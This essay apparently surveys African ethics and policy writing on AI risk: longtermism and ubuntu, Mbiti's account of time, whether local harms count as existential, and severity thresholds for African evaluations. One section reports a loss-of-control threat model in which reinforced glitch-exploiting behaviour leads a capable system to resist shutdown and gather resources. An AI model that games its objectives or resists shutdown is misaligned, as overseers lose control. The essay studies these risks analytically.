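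Drawing on Metz, Jecker and colleagues suggest that African solidarity may condemn sacrificing one person to help many, because each member of a group has a superlative value. This view fits poorly with adding up lives. Raising the number of people helped to a quadrillion would not obviously change the verdict.

Metz's account can include future people, though not easily. Coates summarises it in *Sentience, communal relations and moral status* as the view that a being has moral status to the degree that it can enter friendly or communal relationships with ordinary human beings. Someone born in 2100 will be able to do that. The relationship would be one-way, but Metz allows that a person can take part in a communal relationship simply by receiving other people's solidarity. Extending the account to people who never live is much harder, because they never have any capacities.

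These views do not represent the whole continent. Segun covers only English-language writing from western, southern and eastern Africa, leaves out Francophone work, and warns against treating African ethics as uniform.

### Whose family comes first

Jecker and colleagues read ubuntu as a "family first" ethic and conclude that it is partial towards present people. The reading is plausible, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it, because a family includes grandchildren not yet born, and most people alive today belong to other families. A farmer in Malawi who is partial to her kin might care more about her own descendants in 2120 than about a stranger in Norway today.

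Jecker and colleagues cite Kevin Gary Behrens, a philosopher at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg, who argues along these lines. He holds that African thinkers tend to place past, present and future generations in one community. *Moral Duties Towards Future Generations* (Nyamudo, 2026) sets out the argument that Behrens built on this idea in 2012. Land belongs to all generations, and people alive now should be grateful to the ancestors who looked after it for them. But their gratitude would be hollow if they did not treat their successors as kindly as their ancestors had treated them. The living therefore owe the unborn an environment that can meet their basic needs. Behrens also draws on African thought in *An African account of the moral obligation to preserve biodiversity* to explain why people should prevent the loss of species.

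Nyamudo, who works at the University of South Africa, also quotes a stronger claim from the Ghanaian philosopher Kwasi Wiredu. Wiredu wrote that the rights of the unborn matter so much in traditional African morality that a traditional African would be "nonplussed" to find Western philosophers debating whether such rights exist. He was generalising very broadly, but his claim is almost the reverse of the idea that Westerners care about future people and Africans do not.

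Nyamudo gives two reasons of his own for thinking that future people have dignity. The first is that they belong to the community, because lasting relationships produce new generations. The second is that they influence what living people do, as when expectant parents choose names and set aside clothes and food. He presents the first as a non-religious alternative to the belief that rain mystically links the generations. The first reason is also the better one, because things without dignity, such as storms, influence what people do too.

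The duties in this literature are usually more modest than the longtermist ones. Behrens wrote that a generation could ask its predecessors only to anticipate its basic needs and try to make sure people can meet them "into the indefinite future". This duty extends far into the future, but it is a duty to provide enough, not to make the future population as large or as happy as possible.

Nyamudo argues that present needs should sometimes come before those of future people. He imagines a government that has saved gold for future generations when a storm wrecks many of its citizens' houses. He thinks it should spend the gold on the storm's victims. They are in danger now, whereas the harm to future people is only probable, and the state can save more gold later. But he rejects the idea that African governments should turn to the future only after they have dealt with poverty, inequality and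 unemployment. Those problems will not go away in a few years, and he notes that even the United States has not got rid of poverty.

This is a better argument for putting present people first than the family reading, because one can check its reasons against a particular case. One of those reasons is that a government can rebuild its reserves after a storm, which fails for extinction because nobody can restore humanity after it has died out. Nyamudo's example therefore supports spending on living people when the loss to the future is recoverable, but is much less useful for deciding what to do when it isn't.

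### Mbiti's short future and his critics

*African Religions and Philosophy* (1969), by the Kenyan theologian John Mbiti, is the most useful African source for the view that the far future is a Western preoccupation. Mbiti argued that time in traditional African thought has "a long past, a present and virtually no future".

Mbiti, as Diagne explains in *On Prospective*, held that time consists of events and does not exist apart from them. An event that has not happened cannot be part of time unless it is already on its way, like a harvest people can foresee from the growing crop. Mbiti looked for support in Kikamba and Gikuyu, two Kenyan languages, and found no expressions for a future more than about two years away. He concluded that African peoples did not traditionally plan for the distant future or believe in progress, and that missionaries, Western schooling and modern technology had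 forced the idea of a long future on them.

If this were true, longtermism would be deeply foreign to traditional African thought, and so would pensions and most climate policy.

The Ghanaian philosopher Kwame Gyekye answered Mbiti in 1975. Òkè (2005), in *From an African Ontology to an African Epistemology*, reports Gyekye's two main objections, that Mbiti's account was false of the Akan, Gyekye's own people, who did have a concept of future time, and that Mbiti had generalised to all of Africa from a very small part of it. Gyekye also argued that people who believe in an infinite God contradict themselves if they deny the future. Òkè doubts this, since people might think the future exists for God without claiming to know anything about it themselves. He finds stronger evidence in how people behave. Many Africans plant cash crops, acquire property and arrange inheritances, which would be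 odd if they had no idea of a future. He also says that Africans lack "time-discipline", but he supports this sweeping claim mostly with general remarks about bad government and poor planning.

Diagne thinks that trading counterexamples from different languages is unproductive, because a word's origin does not determine how people use it. In Wolof, his native language, the word for the future literally means "tomorrow", but a mother who says she is working for her children's tomorrow is thinking of their adult lives. English and French speakers use "tomorrow" in the same way. He adds that precolonial farmers planted trees that would take years to bear fruit.

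In *African and Non-African Time*, Lauer (2013), of the University of Ghana, disputes the link between people's concepts of time and their conduct. She observes that one can worry about whether the rain will come or a building will be finished without holding any belief about time itself. Her example is the successful Ghanaian businessman who builds many houses, expands his farms and fosters many children instead of buying shares. He is protecting himself against risk in a way his society respects, though he may seem to ignore the distant future.

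Some scholars still use Mbiti's thesis. *Politics lost in translation* applies it to African states and concludes that Africans do not "bet for the future". Beck and Oyowe (2020), in *Thought experiments and personal identity in Africa*, consider more cautiously whether it might explain why African philosophers seldom use thought experiments about personal identity. This could bear on longtermism, which MacAskill defends partly by asking readers to imagine living every human life. But people unfamiliar with a style of argument can still care a great deal about their descendants. As a claim about Africans in general, Mbiti's thesis looks too weak to support the charge that concern for the future is foreign.

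Diagne also offers a different explanation of why African governments often seem preoccupied with the present. After independence, many of them drew up long-term development plans. The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank then introduced programmes in which they treated balancing the books as urgent and unavoidable, and weak states struggled from day to day. He quotes Alioune Sall, coordinator of the African Futures project in Abidjan, on the "dictatorship of urgencies" that followed. If that is right, outsiders did more to shorten Africa's planning horizon than to lengthen it. Diagne wants governments to recover a long view, by which he means about a generation, not millions of years. Many of the dates that people now give for an AI catastrophe fall within a generation.

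### People who never exist and people who would die

African writing on descent supports duties to people who will exist. Whether there is also a duty to make sure that they exist is another matter, and Jecker and colleagues raise it in reply to MacAskill. He compares longtermists to abolitionists and feminists, whom later generations thank for their efforts. They answer that those campaigners fought the injustices of their own time and helped the generation after them. People whom AI prevents from ever living, by contrast, "are not wronged by never having existed". The argument runs roughly as follows:

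1. An act can wrong someone only if that person exists at some time.
2. If humanity dies out, the people who would have come later never exist at any time.
3. So extinction does not wrong them.

A utilitarian can accept all three steps and reply that an outcome may be bad without wronging anybody. The British philosopher Derek Parfit made this reply hard to dismiss. Suppose a country uses up its resources, and this policy changes who meets whom and therefore which children are born. People two centuries later are poor, but they would not have existed under a thriftier policy, so they cannot complain that using up the resources made them worse off. Most of us still think the policy was bad. But few people think that a couple who decide against having a child have done anything bad to the child, or that each such decision makes the world worse.

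Nyamudo seems closer to the second intuition. He opposes discouraging poor people from having children, but he distinguishes encouraging small families, which a state could do, from trying to reduce the number of living people, which he calls immoral. He also borrows an example from the philosopher Clark Wolf, in which a man alone on an island uses up its one renewable resource to live more comfortably. After his death, others arrive one after another, and none of them can survive. They are plainly his victims because they arrive whatever he does, whereas after an extinction nobody would arrive.

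Behrens and Wiredu may offer another basis for a duty to prevent extinction. Both hold that the living have obligations to their ancestors as well as to their descendants. A generation that carelessly let humanity end would fail the ancestors who had preserved the land for it, whether or not it also wronged the unborn. Neither philosopher was writing about extinction, and the argument will persuade only those who think the dead can be wronged, but it does not depend on adding up lives.

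The point about people who never exist does not apply to the people whom a catastrophe would kill. According to United Nations projections that Nyamudo cites, sub-Saharan Africa will have about 2.2 billion inhabitants in 2054. If AI wiped out humanity that year, they would all die. Many of them are alive now, and killing those born in the meantime would wrong them as surely as killing anyone else. A mother in Kumasi who puts her family first has good reason to want to prevent this, even without considering people in the year 10,000. The 2023 extinction statement does not mention the distant future either.

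This reply to the charge of longtermism seems to me decisive as far as it goes, but it has a price.

The number of lives at stake falls from a quadrillion to perhaps eight or ten billion. Extinction would still kill far more people than any other disaster, but preventing it no longer takes priority over malaria nets regardless of how unlikely it is. The comparison depends on how likely extinction is and how much a given sum of money would reduce the risk. The reply also covers only part of what Bostrom meant by existential risk. If people lived well on Earth for as long as it stayed habitable but never settled anywhere else, a longtermist might count that as an enormous loss, though it is hard to see who a relational ethicist would say had suffered it.

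### Who does the sums

The remaining objection to longtermism concerns how people weigh the present against the future, and who does the weighing. Metz's account gives a principled reason to refuse to sacrifice living people for a large enough number of possible ones. Critics outside African philosophy have similar misgivings. *Radical longtermism and the seduction of endless growth*, a critique of MacAskill's book, objects that longtermism reduces people, animals and the natural world to "calculations about value maximization". Ubuntu gives a fuller account of what these calculations leave out.

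On the second point, Nyamudo discusses a debate among South African philosophers about whether poverty should limit people's right to have children. One of them recommends small families because large ones and poverty often go together. Nyamudo replies that decisions about the future belong to everyone, and that leaving them to "the rich and powerful" is too narrow. Concern for future generations can easily become a reason to manage the poor. Jecker and colleagues see a similar danger in the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu's suggestion that biomedical enhancement might one day make people less biased towards what is near in time and place. Jecker and colleagues ask whose moral views would need enhancing, and object that the procedure would shut out other views.

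Segun adds that AI systems built in the Global North spread their makers' values to African users, whether or not the makers intend it. He mainly criticizes the pursuit of profit, but the same worry applies to utilitarianism. If governments came to rely on such systems to compare policies, they could also adopt a contested way of weighing lives that was built into the software.

Those who refuse to add up lives still have to choose, though. A health ministry that pays for a pandemic laboratory may have to close some clinics, and Metz's principle requires it to respect the patients who lose out but doesn't determine how many clinics to close. Nyamudo ends with much the same difficulty and leaves it to later research to work out what poor states must do to provide for future generations.

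## The claim that some harms in Africa are already existential

Some writers reject the contrast between present harms and existential risk. They think researchers in rich countries define "existential" too narrowly, and that AI already endangers people in Africa and elsewhere in the Global South in ways that should count as existential.

Calling a harm "existential" brings it priority and funding. Kasirzadeh (2024), of Carnegie Mellon University, notes in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that Geoffrey Hinton, in a 2023 CNN interview, distinguished his worries from Timnit Gebru's, which he did not consider "existentially serious". Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, report that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy had given $196 million by December 2021 for work on potential risks from AI, not all of them existential. They want the study of existential risk to diversify its definitions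 and make room for democratic deliberation.

### Weapons, jobs and waste

In *Existentially Adverse Outcomes from AI in the Global South*, a guest essay for the AI Now Institute, Aditya Singh and Daniel Vale argue that people in the Global South face dangers from AI "of equivalent magnitude and moral significance" to those in the literature on superintelligence. They discuss Africa as one of several regions in the South. Singh was then a doctoral student at Edinburgh, and Vale was one at Leiden.

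Singh and Vale's military case concerns weapons that find or attack targets with little human control. Northern countries develop these weapons and use them mostly on people in the South. Singh and Vale mention American and Israeli operations in the Middle East, North Africa and the Horn of Africa. They also cite a 2021 United Nations report on Libya, where weapons that could pick out targets after launch attacked retreating forces and supply convoys. For civilian deaths, however, they rely partly on a 2012 study of drones, which human pilots flew remotely at the time. Some of the killing they describe therefore has little to do with AI. The Libyan attacks are connected to AI, but they threatened retreating soldiers, not the survival of Libyans as a people.

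The economic case is a forecast that companies that moved work to the South to save on wages may stop once machines are cheaper still. Singh and Vale cite call centres in the Philippines and a Bloomberg report that bots were used almost 25% of the time in 2021, up from less than 10% before the pandemic. They expect the resulting layoffs to threaten people's survival, since many post-colonial states have weak safety nets. That could happen, but the share of calls that bots answer doesn't show how many people lost their jobs or what became of them.

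Their environmental case covers mining minerals for hardware and dumping electronic waste in countries with underfunded regulators. One of their sources is a 2013 study of Ghanaians who recycle such waste for a living. That trade is older than the current AI boom, which may be making it worse. All three cases involve serious harm, but none of the evidence comes close to supporting the claim of "equivalent magnitude".

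Singh and Vale's better argument draws on Bostrom's own typology of existential catastrophes, which includes "flawed realisation", in which humanity reaches technological maturity in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". They propose that a world which escaped a hostile superintelligence, or even built a benevolent one, should fit that description if doing so caused ecological collapse and widespread misery among vulnerable populations.

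This seems a fair reading of Bostrom if the misery could never end. If machines permanently served a rich minority while everyone else stayed destitute, humanity would survive but lose most of its potential. But the word "irremediably" excludes most of what Singh and Vale describe, because governments can ban a weapon, support a call-centre worker who has lost her job and clean up a dump. That these harms can be remedied is a large part of the reason for urging governments to act now.

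### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Singh and Vale also object that most writing on existential risk looks only at the source of danger, such as an asteroid or a superintelligence. How much damage it does depends on who is in its way and how well they can cope. They take this idea from Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), whose *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, first published in 2018, borrows a formula from disaster research:

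risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

A hazard is an external source of danger. Vulnerability is a weakness in a society that makes it more likely to succumb, and exposure is how much the hazard and the vulnerability come into contact. An earthquake, for example, is a hazard. A town is exposed if it stands in an earthquake zone, and vulnerable if its buildings would collapse in one.

Liu and colleagues use the formula to argue that slow, interconnected processes might destroy a civilisation as surely as one spectacular event. Unemployment, cyberattacks and computer-generated propaganda, though not catastrophes in themselves, could together damage relations between states until governments could no longer cooperate against pandemics or climate change.

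They largely keep Bostrom's account of the outcome, however. They still worry about human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential, and object only that researchers have studied too few of the ways it could happen. Singh and Vale use the framework but apply it to the existence of populations in the South instead of humanity's. The formula cannot justify that change, because it helps to estimate the size of a risk only after someone has chosen the group at risk.

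Liu and colleagues also concede that exposure and vulnerability hardly matter for a few enormous hazards. A machine able to kill everyone would kill people in Oslo and Lilongwe alike. Differences between countries matter much more in smaller failures.

### Failures that look ordinary elsewhere

Liz Orembo, who sits on the technical committee for Kenya's AI policy, writes about smaller failures of this kind. In her July 2026 article, she distinguishes model risks from deployment risks. Model risks, such as deception, cyberattacks and help with biological weapons, come from what a system can do. Deployment risks arise where institutions use it, and include discrimination, surveillance and decisions that nobody can challenge. She calls the worries about frontier models legitimate, but thinks that international testing covers them and mostly misses deployment risks.

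Besides the credit scoring that shuts out informal workers, her examples include a digital identity scheme that citizens cannot realistically refuse and an automated welfare system that offers no appeal. She writes that such failures "are existential especially because of the nature of their slow violence". The literary scholar Rob Nixon popularised the phrase "slow violence" for damage, such as pollution, that builds up too gradually to look like violence. For example, a trader who cannot borrow can lose her stock one season and her stall the next without any newspaper reporting it.

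Orembo explains why the same system can be tolerable in one country and dangerous in another. Safety rules tend to be written for countries with working courts, data protection authorities with real powers, reliable electricity, jobs that leave records, and a press able to expose failures. Suppose a law makes a lender publish a report on how its scoring model treats different groups. The report may change what the lender does if journalists read it, the regulator can issue fines, and a court will hear rejected borrowers, but without them the lender can comply with the law and change nothing.

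This is a strong argument about regulation, and it doesn't depend on calling anything existential. But the line between model risks and deployment risks is less clear than Orembo suggests. She counts language failures as deployment risks and mentions a finding by the UN's scientific panel that machines have translated "antibiotics" as "insecticides". A model that does this is faulty before any clinic installs it. Testers in London could find the fault if they tested the language, just as they look for deception. Much of what Orembo wants would fit into existing model tests if testers added more languages and settings.

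### One faulty model in two countries

To illustrate the formula, suppose two countries introduce the same AI tool to advise health workers, and it gives dangerous advice in one in every thousand consultations. In the first country, most patients see a doctor who doesn't use the tool, and staff catch nearly all its mistakes. In the second, clinics use it far more because they have few doctors, and tired nurses have little time to check its advice.

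| | Well-staffed country | Short-staffed country |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard: consultations with dangerous advice | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Exposure: consultations a year using the tool | 500,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Vulnerability: dangerous advice that nobody catches | 2% | 40% |
| Patients harmed in a year | 10 | 800 |

The second country suffers eighty times the harm from the same model because its exposure is four times higher and its vulnerability twenty times higher. Engineers could spare 400 of its patients a year by halving the error rate. The health ministry could spare as many by hiring enough nurses to catch 80% of the mistakes instead of 60%. If the model also made five times as many mistakes in the local language, the number of patients harmed each year would rise to 4,000.

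The setting is realistic even though the numbers are made up. *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* (Ireri, Abungu and colleagues, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced a $50 million plan to bring AI tools to 1,000 primary clinics in Rwanda and other African countries. Only 40% of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable electricity. The region has 1.55 doctors, nurses and midwives per 1,000 people, about a third of the 4.45 the World Health Organization considers necessary for universal health coverage. These shortages are also the best reason to want the tool, and a full comparison would have to count the patients it helps.

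### A threshold that depends on the country

Neither Orembo nor the formula sets a threshold for when a harm is grave enough for special treatment. Ireri and colleagues propose one for "severe" risks from frontier AI. They define these risks by "critical harm", which means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or an economic loss equal to 5% of a country's GDP. Several of the team work at the ILINA Program and the University of Cape Town, and Cecil Abungu also has a post at Cambridge.

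Ireri and colleagues use a percentage of output because companies have set their thresholds with rich countries in mind. Anthropic and OpenAI define the worst harms as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A loss of $200 billion would be about one and a half times Kenya's annual output, and Ireri and colleagues expect it to exhaust the country's foreign reserves and lead to a bailout lasting decades. They call this "an existential crisis". The same loss would cost Britain about 6% of its output, and Britain would recover better because it could borrow to cover much of it. But the loss would pass the researchers' 5% test in both countries, since 5% of the 2024 figure in the World Bank's *Gross Domestic Product for United Kingdom* is about $184 billion.

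Under the new threshold, a loss of about $746 million would be severe in Malawi, where output was $14.92 billion in 2025 according to the World Bank's *Gross Domestic Product for Malawi*. That is roughly $34 for each of the country's 22.2 million people. The United States produced $30.77 trillion that year, according to the World Bank figure in Trading Economics' *United States*, so its threshold would be about $1.54 trillion, more than 2,000 times as high. An AI failure that cost Malawi $800 million would count as severe for Ireri and colleagues, but it would fall short of the companies' thresholds and the $1 billion threshold in recent California and New York laws.

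The rule works less well in large economies, because a trillion-dollar loss in the United States would not count as severe. This hardly matters for African evaluators, but it is a reason to add the percentage to existing thresholds rather than replace them. The threshold also changes from year to year. Malawi's GDP was only $11.31 billion in 2024, which gives a threshold of $566 million. Output is unlikely to have grown by a third in a year, so prices and the official exchange rate probably explain most of the change. An average threshold over the five years to 2025, about $644 million, would be steadier.

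Ireri and colleagues use the same number of deaths for every country, whatever its population. They chose the number by looking at African disasters, including the violence after Côte d'Ivoire's 2010 election, which killed at least 3,000 people in five months. They also count hundreds of deaths within weeks, with events such as the November 2020 attacks in the Ethiopian town of Axum in mind. Fixed numbers make sense here because a life in Malawi is worth as much as one in America, whereas the effect of losing a dollar depends on how many one has.

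### Sudden harms and slow ones

Ireri and colleagues call a risk severe only if it passes two further tests, amplification and suddenness. Amplification means that the harm would not have reached the threshold without frontier AI, and suddenness means that it breaks sharply with what came before. If AI caused 1,000 deaths over a decade, they would treat that as a social effect of the technology and leave it to other methods. They want evaluators with little money to focus on the dangers where testing could do the most good.

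Most of Orembo's examples fail at least one of these tests. Lenders often use simple statistical models rather than frontier AI, and a bank might refuse an informal worker anyway because she has no payslips. Even if a frontier model caused the refusals, people would lose access to credit gradually. The example of the mistranslated medicine is more likely to qualify, but only if the mistranslation harmed very many people in a short time.

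Ireri and colleagues justify the suddenness test by assuming that harm spread over a long period "may be easier to manage and recover from". Orembo's argument gives reason to doubt this. A slow harm is easier to manage if somebody records it, complains about it and has the power to stop it, and she is writing about places where the institutions that do this are weak. In the invented example, a hospital with good records might notice that poisonings jumped in the month the tool arrived, while a clinic without them would see a few more sick patients each week. The harm could then fail the suddenness test partly because nobody was measuring it.

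Their main illustration raises a similar problem. Between 1955 and 1969 the World Health Organization ran a campaign to eradicate malaria, largely by spraying insecticide, with little local variation. It succeeded in many regions but failed in Africa, where health systems were weaker and more people were exposed. In 2021 malaria was still the continent's fourth most common cause of death. The example shows well how one hazard can do unequal damage, but malaria kills people steadily. If an AI system also killed people steadily, evaluators using this framework would set that harm aside.

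That may still be the right division of labour. Somebody who tests a model before its release can check whether it will help to make a nerve agent, but can't easily foresee ten years of lending decisions. Regulators and researchers need to keep monitoring for slow harms after the release. Governments and donors may fund the tests and neglect this monitoring, because "severe" sounds like "most important" even when writers use it to limit scope.

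### How far the word can stretch

Kasirzadeh sets a stricter test for when slow harms count as existential. Toby Ord has written that an existential catastrophe must be a single decisive event, but she argues that smaller disruptions could also cause one, by gradually weakening society until an otherwise manageable shock led to a collapse from which it could not recover. She illustrates this with an imagined 2040 in which fabricated media have ruined public debate, criminals use networks of household devices to attack power grids, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025.

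This extends the concept, but the outcome is still the irreversible collapse of civilisation. Kasirzadeh adds that not every social risk has existential implications. Unfair credit scoring would qualify only if it helped to cause such a collapse, and someone would have to show how. Her scenario is a thought experiment, not an estimate of how likely this is. It would also be a poor way to defend the trader who lost her stall, because it would count her loss only as a contribution to the collapse of civilisation, when the loss was already serious in itself.

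Orembo, by contrast, uses "existential" in its everyday sense, in which a threat is existential if it endangers the survival of whatever is being discussed, such as a firm, a state or a family's livelihood. This usage is correct, but it concerns a different subject from human extinction. If "existential" covers both a refused loan and the death of everyone, a government can no longer tell from the word what kind of response a danger requires. A lender can reconsider, a court can award damages, and new rules can correct earlier mistakes, but extinction can only be prevented. A ministry that had fixed a loan app and an AI company that had tested for biological weapons could also both claim to have dealt with existential risk, and both would be using the word correctly.

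The wider usage could also hurt the people it is meant to help. It implies that a harm must be existential to deserve urgent attention, and exclusion from credit will always seem less existential than extinction. Campaigners do better to say that the exclusion is unjust, that it is happening now and that a regulator could stop it. Orembo uses "existential" only once, and her case for testing AI systems in African conditions would be just as strong without it.

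Bostrom's definition excludes the destruction of a whole people, which is harder to defend. If a government used automated weapons to exterminate a minority, the loss would be permanent, and no later reform could compensate the victims. That makes it much closer to extinction than to a refused loan, even though most of humanity would survive. Singh and Vale would have good reason to ask why such a loss should rank below the "existential", but their cases concern casualties, unemployment and waste.

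## The African case for working on both

Other researchers use "existential" in roughly Bostrom's sense and argue that African governments have their own reasons to care about existential risk, and should care no less about surveillance or lost jobs. They argue that more capable AI would probably make most of today's harms worse, and that countries with weak courts and few formal jobs are badly placed to cope with either present harms or existential risk.

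*Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, 2024) makes this case at the greatest length. Cecil Abungu is a doctoral student at Cambridge and coordinates the ILINA Program, which helps Africans start careers in research on existential risk from AI. Marie Victoire Iradukunda was studying law at Harvard when the paper appeared. One of their three co-authors worked at a Canadian think tank, another worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, and the third was an undergraduate at Strathmore University and a researcher at ILINA. The five define "highly capable AI" as systems that do economically valuable mental work at least as well as people and can pursue long-term goals with little supervision. In December 2024 they expected such systems within five to ten years.

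### Five weaknesses and the harms they invite

Abungu and colleagues begin with weaknesses that many poorer countries share: economies that rely on cheap labour, recurring armed conflict, weak state institutions, high trust in technology, and cultures that richer countries already overshadow. They then describe six ways highly capable AI could do harm, five of them through one of these weaknesses.

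The economic route starts from how poorer countries have usually tried to grow: by exporting goods made with cheap labour and, more recently, by selling office work such as telemarketing and IT support. If software can do that office work for less than a person in Nairobi charges, companies in rich countries have little reason to send it abroad, and robots could later have the same effect on factory work. Most of the profits would go to the countries that build the models. A country that loses these exports has less money for schools and clinics, and less bargaining power with richer states.

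AI may already be affecting some jobs in Africa. Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025) report in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* that a chatbot at the telecoms company MTN has affected the number of call-centre staff, though their source is a website's article on which jobs AI will replace. Many more people could be at risk in Kenya, where an industry association counts almost two million digital workers.

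AI could make it easier for leaders to attack, because those who send machines lose fewer soldiers and face less anger at home. Small groups gain abilities, such as accurate aiming, that used to take training, and two automated systems could react to each other's mistakes before any commander could step in. Africa had around 31 conflicts involving states in 2020. Some experts doubt that armed groups in poor countries could get the most advanced weapons, since they lack the knowledge and computing power to build them. Abungu and colleagues reply that these groups would not have to build them. Foreign powers have been accused of sending drones to both sides in Sudan, smugglers already move adapted commercial drones, and prices tend to fall. This reply is convincing because it describes how such groups arm themselves now.

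The third route leads to dictatorships that last longer. Rulers need many loyal people to watch everybody and soldiers willing to shoot protesters. Autonomous software could watch people continuously, and armed machines would not refuse an order out of conscience. Courts and civil society could resist, but in many countries they are weak, corrupt or short of money. Segun and colleagues report that police in Uganda have already said facial recognition cameras helped them arrest more than 836 suspects. Abungu and colleagues overstate their case when they call it "infinitely likely" that later rulers will feel emboldened to copy earlier ones. About 25 of 45 African countries had lived under one-party or military rule by 1980, and a number of them have since become more democratic.

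Their evidence is weakest on manipulation. They expect future systems to know a great deal about each user and talk so naturally that people treat them as friends. They argue that people in poorer countries would be easier to manipulate because they trust technology more and have had less schooling. One survey they cite did find higher trust in Brazil, India, China and South Africa than in richer countries, but only one of those four is African. They take their literacy rate for sub-Saharan Africa from a safari company's website. Their evidence that schooling helps people resist comes from studies of misinformation, and they say only that much the same could be true of manipulation. Educated people who use chatbots every day may well be in more danger than less educated people who never use them.

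The cultural route begins with training. Language models learn mostly from text that over-represents the West, and companies then adjust them using people's ratings of their answers or a written set of principles. Abungu and colleagues cite a study that compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5 Turbo and attributed the newer model's far more secular values to such ratings. If every bank and ministry adopts systems like this, people outside the West will have to live with Western assumptions about what is normal. Abungu and colleagues think further training on local data would not help much, because it leaves the model's basic judgements in place. Segun and colleagues, however, expect locally trained versions to be more accurate and less biased. Both could be right if local training corrects facts and vocabulary more easily than it changes ideas of right and wrong.

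All five harms already exist in a milder form, so a government can start work on them without believing any forecast about superintelligence. But critics can easily reply that a government could deal with the cameras and job losses that exist today and leave the future versions until they arrive.

### Extinction is a different kind of route

The sixth route is loss of control over a system whose goals differ from what people want. Abungu and colleagues add to the usual account that people who rate a model's answers sometimes approve of bad behaviour by mistake and so reinforce it. They point to game-playing programs that won by exploiting glitches instead of playing well. A much more capable system with the same tendency might resist being shut down, gather resources, and eventually cause mass death or human extinction.

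None of the five weaknesses makes anyone more likely to die in an extinction. Africans would have the same stake as everyone else, so the paper's claim that highly capable AI would hurt poorer countries disproportionately doesn't apply to extinction, its worst case. Abungu and colleagues instead argue that mass deaths in poor countries would be particularly unjust if they came from a technology that rich countries had built and mainly profited from.

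They also write that extinction would conflict with the care for future generations found in many communities' traditions. Their only reference for this is a 1955 work by Isaac Schapera on southern Africa. Work by Behrens and Wiredu would have supported it much better.

Africans' equal stake in preventing extinction still matters because they have so little say over the AI companies that might cause it. A nurse in Mombasa has as much to lose as an engineer in San Francisco, but only the engineer's government can inspect those companies.

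### Why ordinary AI policy might not be enough

Abungu and colleagues disagree that governments should deal only with today's harms, because they doubt that national regulation could do much about highly capable AI once it existed. People could get round a ban by using virtual private networks, which disguise where a user is, and the data centres that run the systems would often be in another country. To their knowledge, no regulator in the Global South had yet investigated how AI was being used in its own society. They conclude that poorer countries should try to influence these systems while companies are still developing them, for instance by appointing expert groups on highly capable AI and forming coalitions to press Western governments and companies.

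This seems right about control of the technology. A stronger data protection office in Kampala can restrain the Ugandan police, but it has no influence over what a company in California trains. It is much less clear that a coalition would have any influence, and Abungu and colleagues give no example of poorer countries changing what an AI company builds.

Following their advice would also take experts and money. They insist that being serious about AI in general "is not enough", so somebody has to work on highly capable AI in particular. Yet they also say that AI experts and money are scarce in these countries and that other priorities are endless. A critic could cite that sentence to argue against setting up the expert groups.

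### Is safety a luxury?

The Nigerian businessman Tony Elumelu has said that Africa should not even talk about AI while it lacks basic electricity. In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) examine a related view, that AI safety is a luxury for countries that have already met basic needs. They find that African governments talk a great deal about AI's opportunities and much less about its dangers, and ask whether poverty justifies this.

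They divide AI safety into proximate and structural safety. Proximate safety covers near-term risks from existing systems, such as disinformation, surveillance, bias and cybercrime. Structural safety covers longer-term risks, including concentrated power, weaker democratic control and advanced systems that pursue the wrong goals. They consider neither more important than the other.

Iluobe and Selvan allow that the luxury view has some merit, since a government with too few hospitals will naturally spend less on uncertain dangers. But they reject it because many of the risks have already arrived, so dealing with them can't be put off like a purchase. They also argue that politics helps create the apparent trade-off between safety and development, which they call "largely artificial". Governments speak of AI in very hopeful terms, and large technology companies influence which issues reach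 the agenda.

The first reason strongly supports work on proximate safety, because a voter who hears a faked recording needs protection now, whether or not her village has electricity. It gives less support to work on misaligned systems, which Iluobe and Selvan themselves count among the longer-term risks. The second reason helps explain why governments neglect safety, but they would still have to pay officials to check AI systems, no matter who shaped the agenda.

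They also don't address the question that divides critics of extinction warnings from everyone else. They call the trade-off between safety and innovation artificial. Most critics would agree, and would happily see a ministry delay a facial recognition contract until somebody had tested the system. But the critics doubt that a ministry should spend any of its safety money on extinction risk.

### How one kind of harm could lead to another

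Iluobe and Selvan reply to those critics that proximate failures can make structural risks worse. Disinformation makes it harder for voters to hold leaders to account. Unaccountable leaders weaken the bodies that oversee them, which makes it easier for a few people to use AI to gather power. On this argument, a government that fights disinformation also helps reduce structural risks.

They take their examples of the first step from Segun and colleagues, who describe two elections. In Ghana, OpenAI banned accounts belonging to a self-described youth organisation that had used ChatGPT to write comments and articles to try to influence the presidential vote. Segun and colleagues also say that altered audio clips and automated accounts worsened ethnic tensions in Kenya in 2022, but they cite only a BBC article on misinformation about academic qualifications. Neither case shows the later steps,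 in which oversight weakens and power concentrates. Those steps are plausible, and many African rulers have taken them without AI.

The argument also covers only part of structural safety. It connects disinformation to concentrated power, but disinformation in Nairobi doesn't make a model in California pursue the wrong goals. Disinformation would be much more closely connected to loss of control in the United States or China, where it could weaken public oversight and leave AI companies freer to take risks. For most African countries, work on present harms is therefore a good way to guard against an AI-assisted dictatorship but does little to prevent extinction.

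### Decisions that are hard to reverse

Iluobe and Selvan also think that waiting narrows a country's options, because infrastructure, standards and governance arrangements are hard to change once people depend on them. This is a better objection to the luxury view than either of the two they offer against it directly, because people can usually buy a luxury later on similar terms, while a country that puts off safety may face much worse terms.

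Suppose a health ministry moves its patient records to a foreign company's servers. Before signing, the ministry can ask for outside audits and for the right to leave with its data. Ten years later, every clinic uses the company's software and moving would take years, so the company can refuse new conditions. Deals on this scale are already under way. Segun and colleagues mention Huawei's plan to invest $430 million in African data centres, and a $1 billion digital project for Kenya that Microsoft announced with the technology company G42 in 2024.

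International rules may be easier to change than servers. Iluobe and Selvan worry that a few powerful countries are writing rules for advanced AI now, while only one African country belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes. That is a good reason to join early. But governments shifted the focus of their AI summits from frontier risks at Bletchley to investment and access in New Delhi in little more than two years, so countries that join late may still be able to change the agenda, though they will probably have to work harder.

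### A definition with room for every danger

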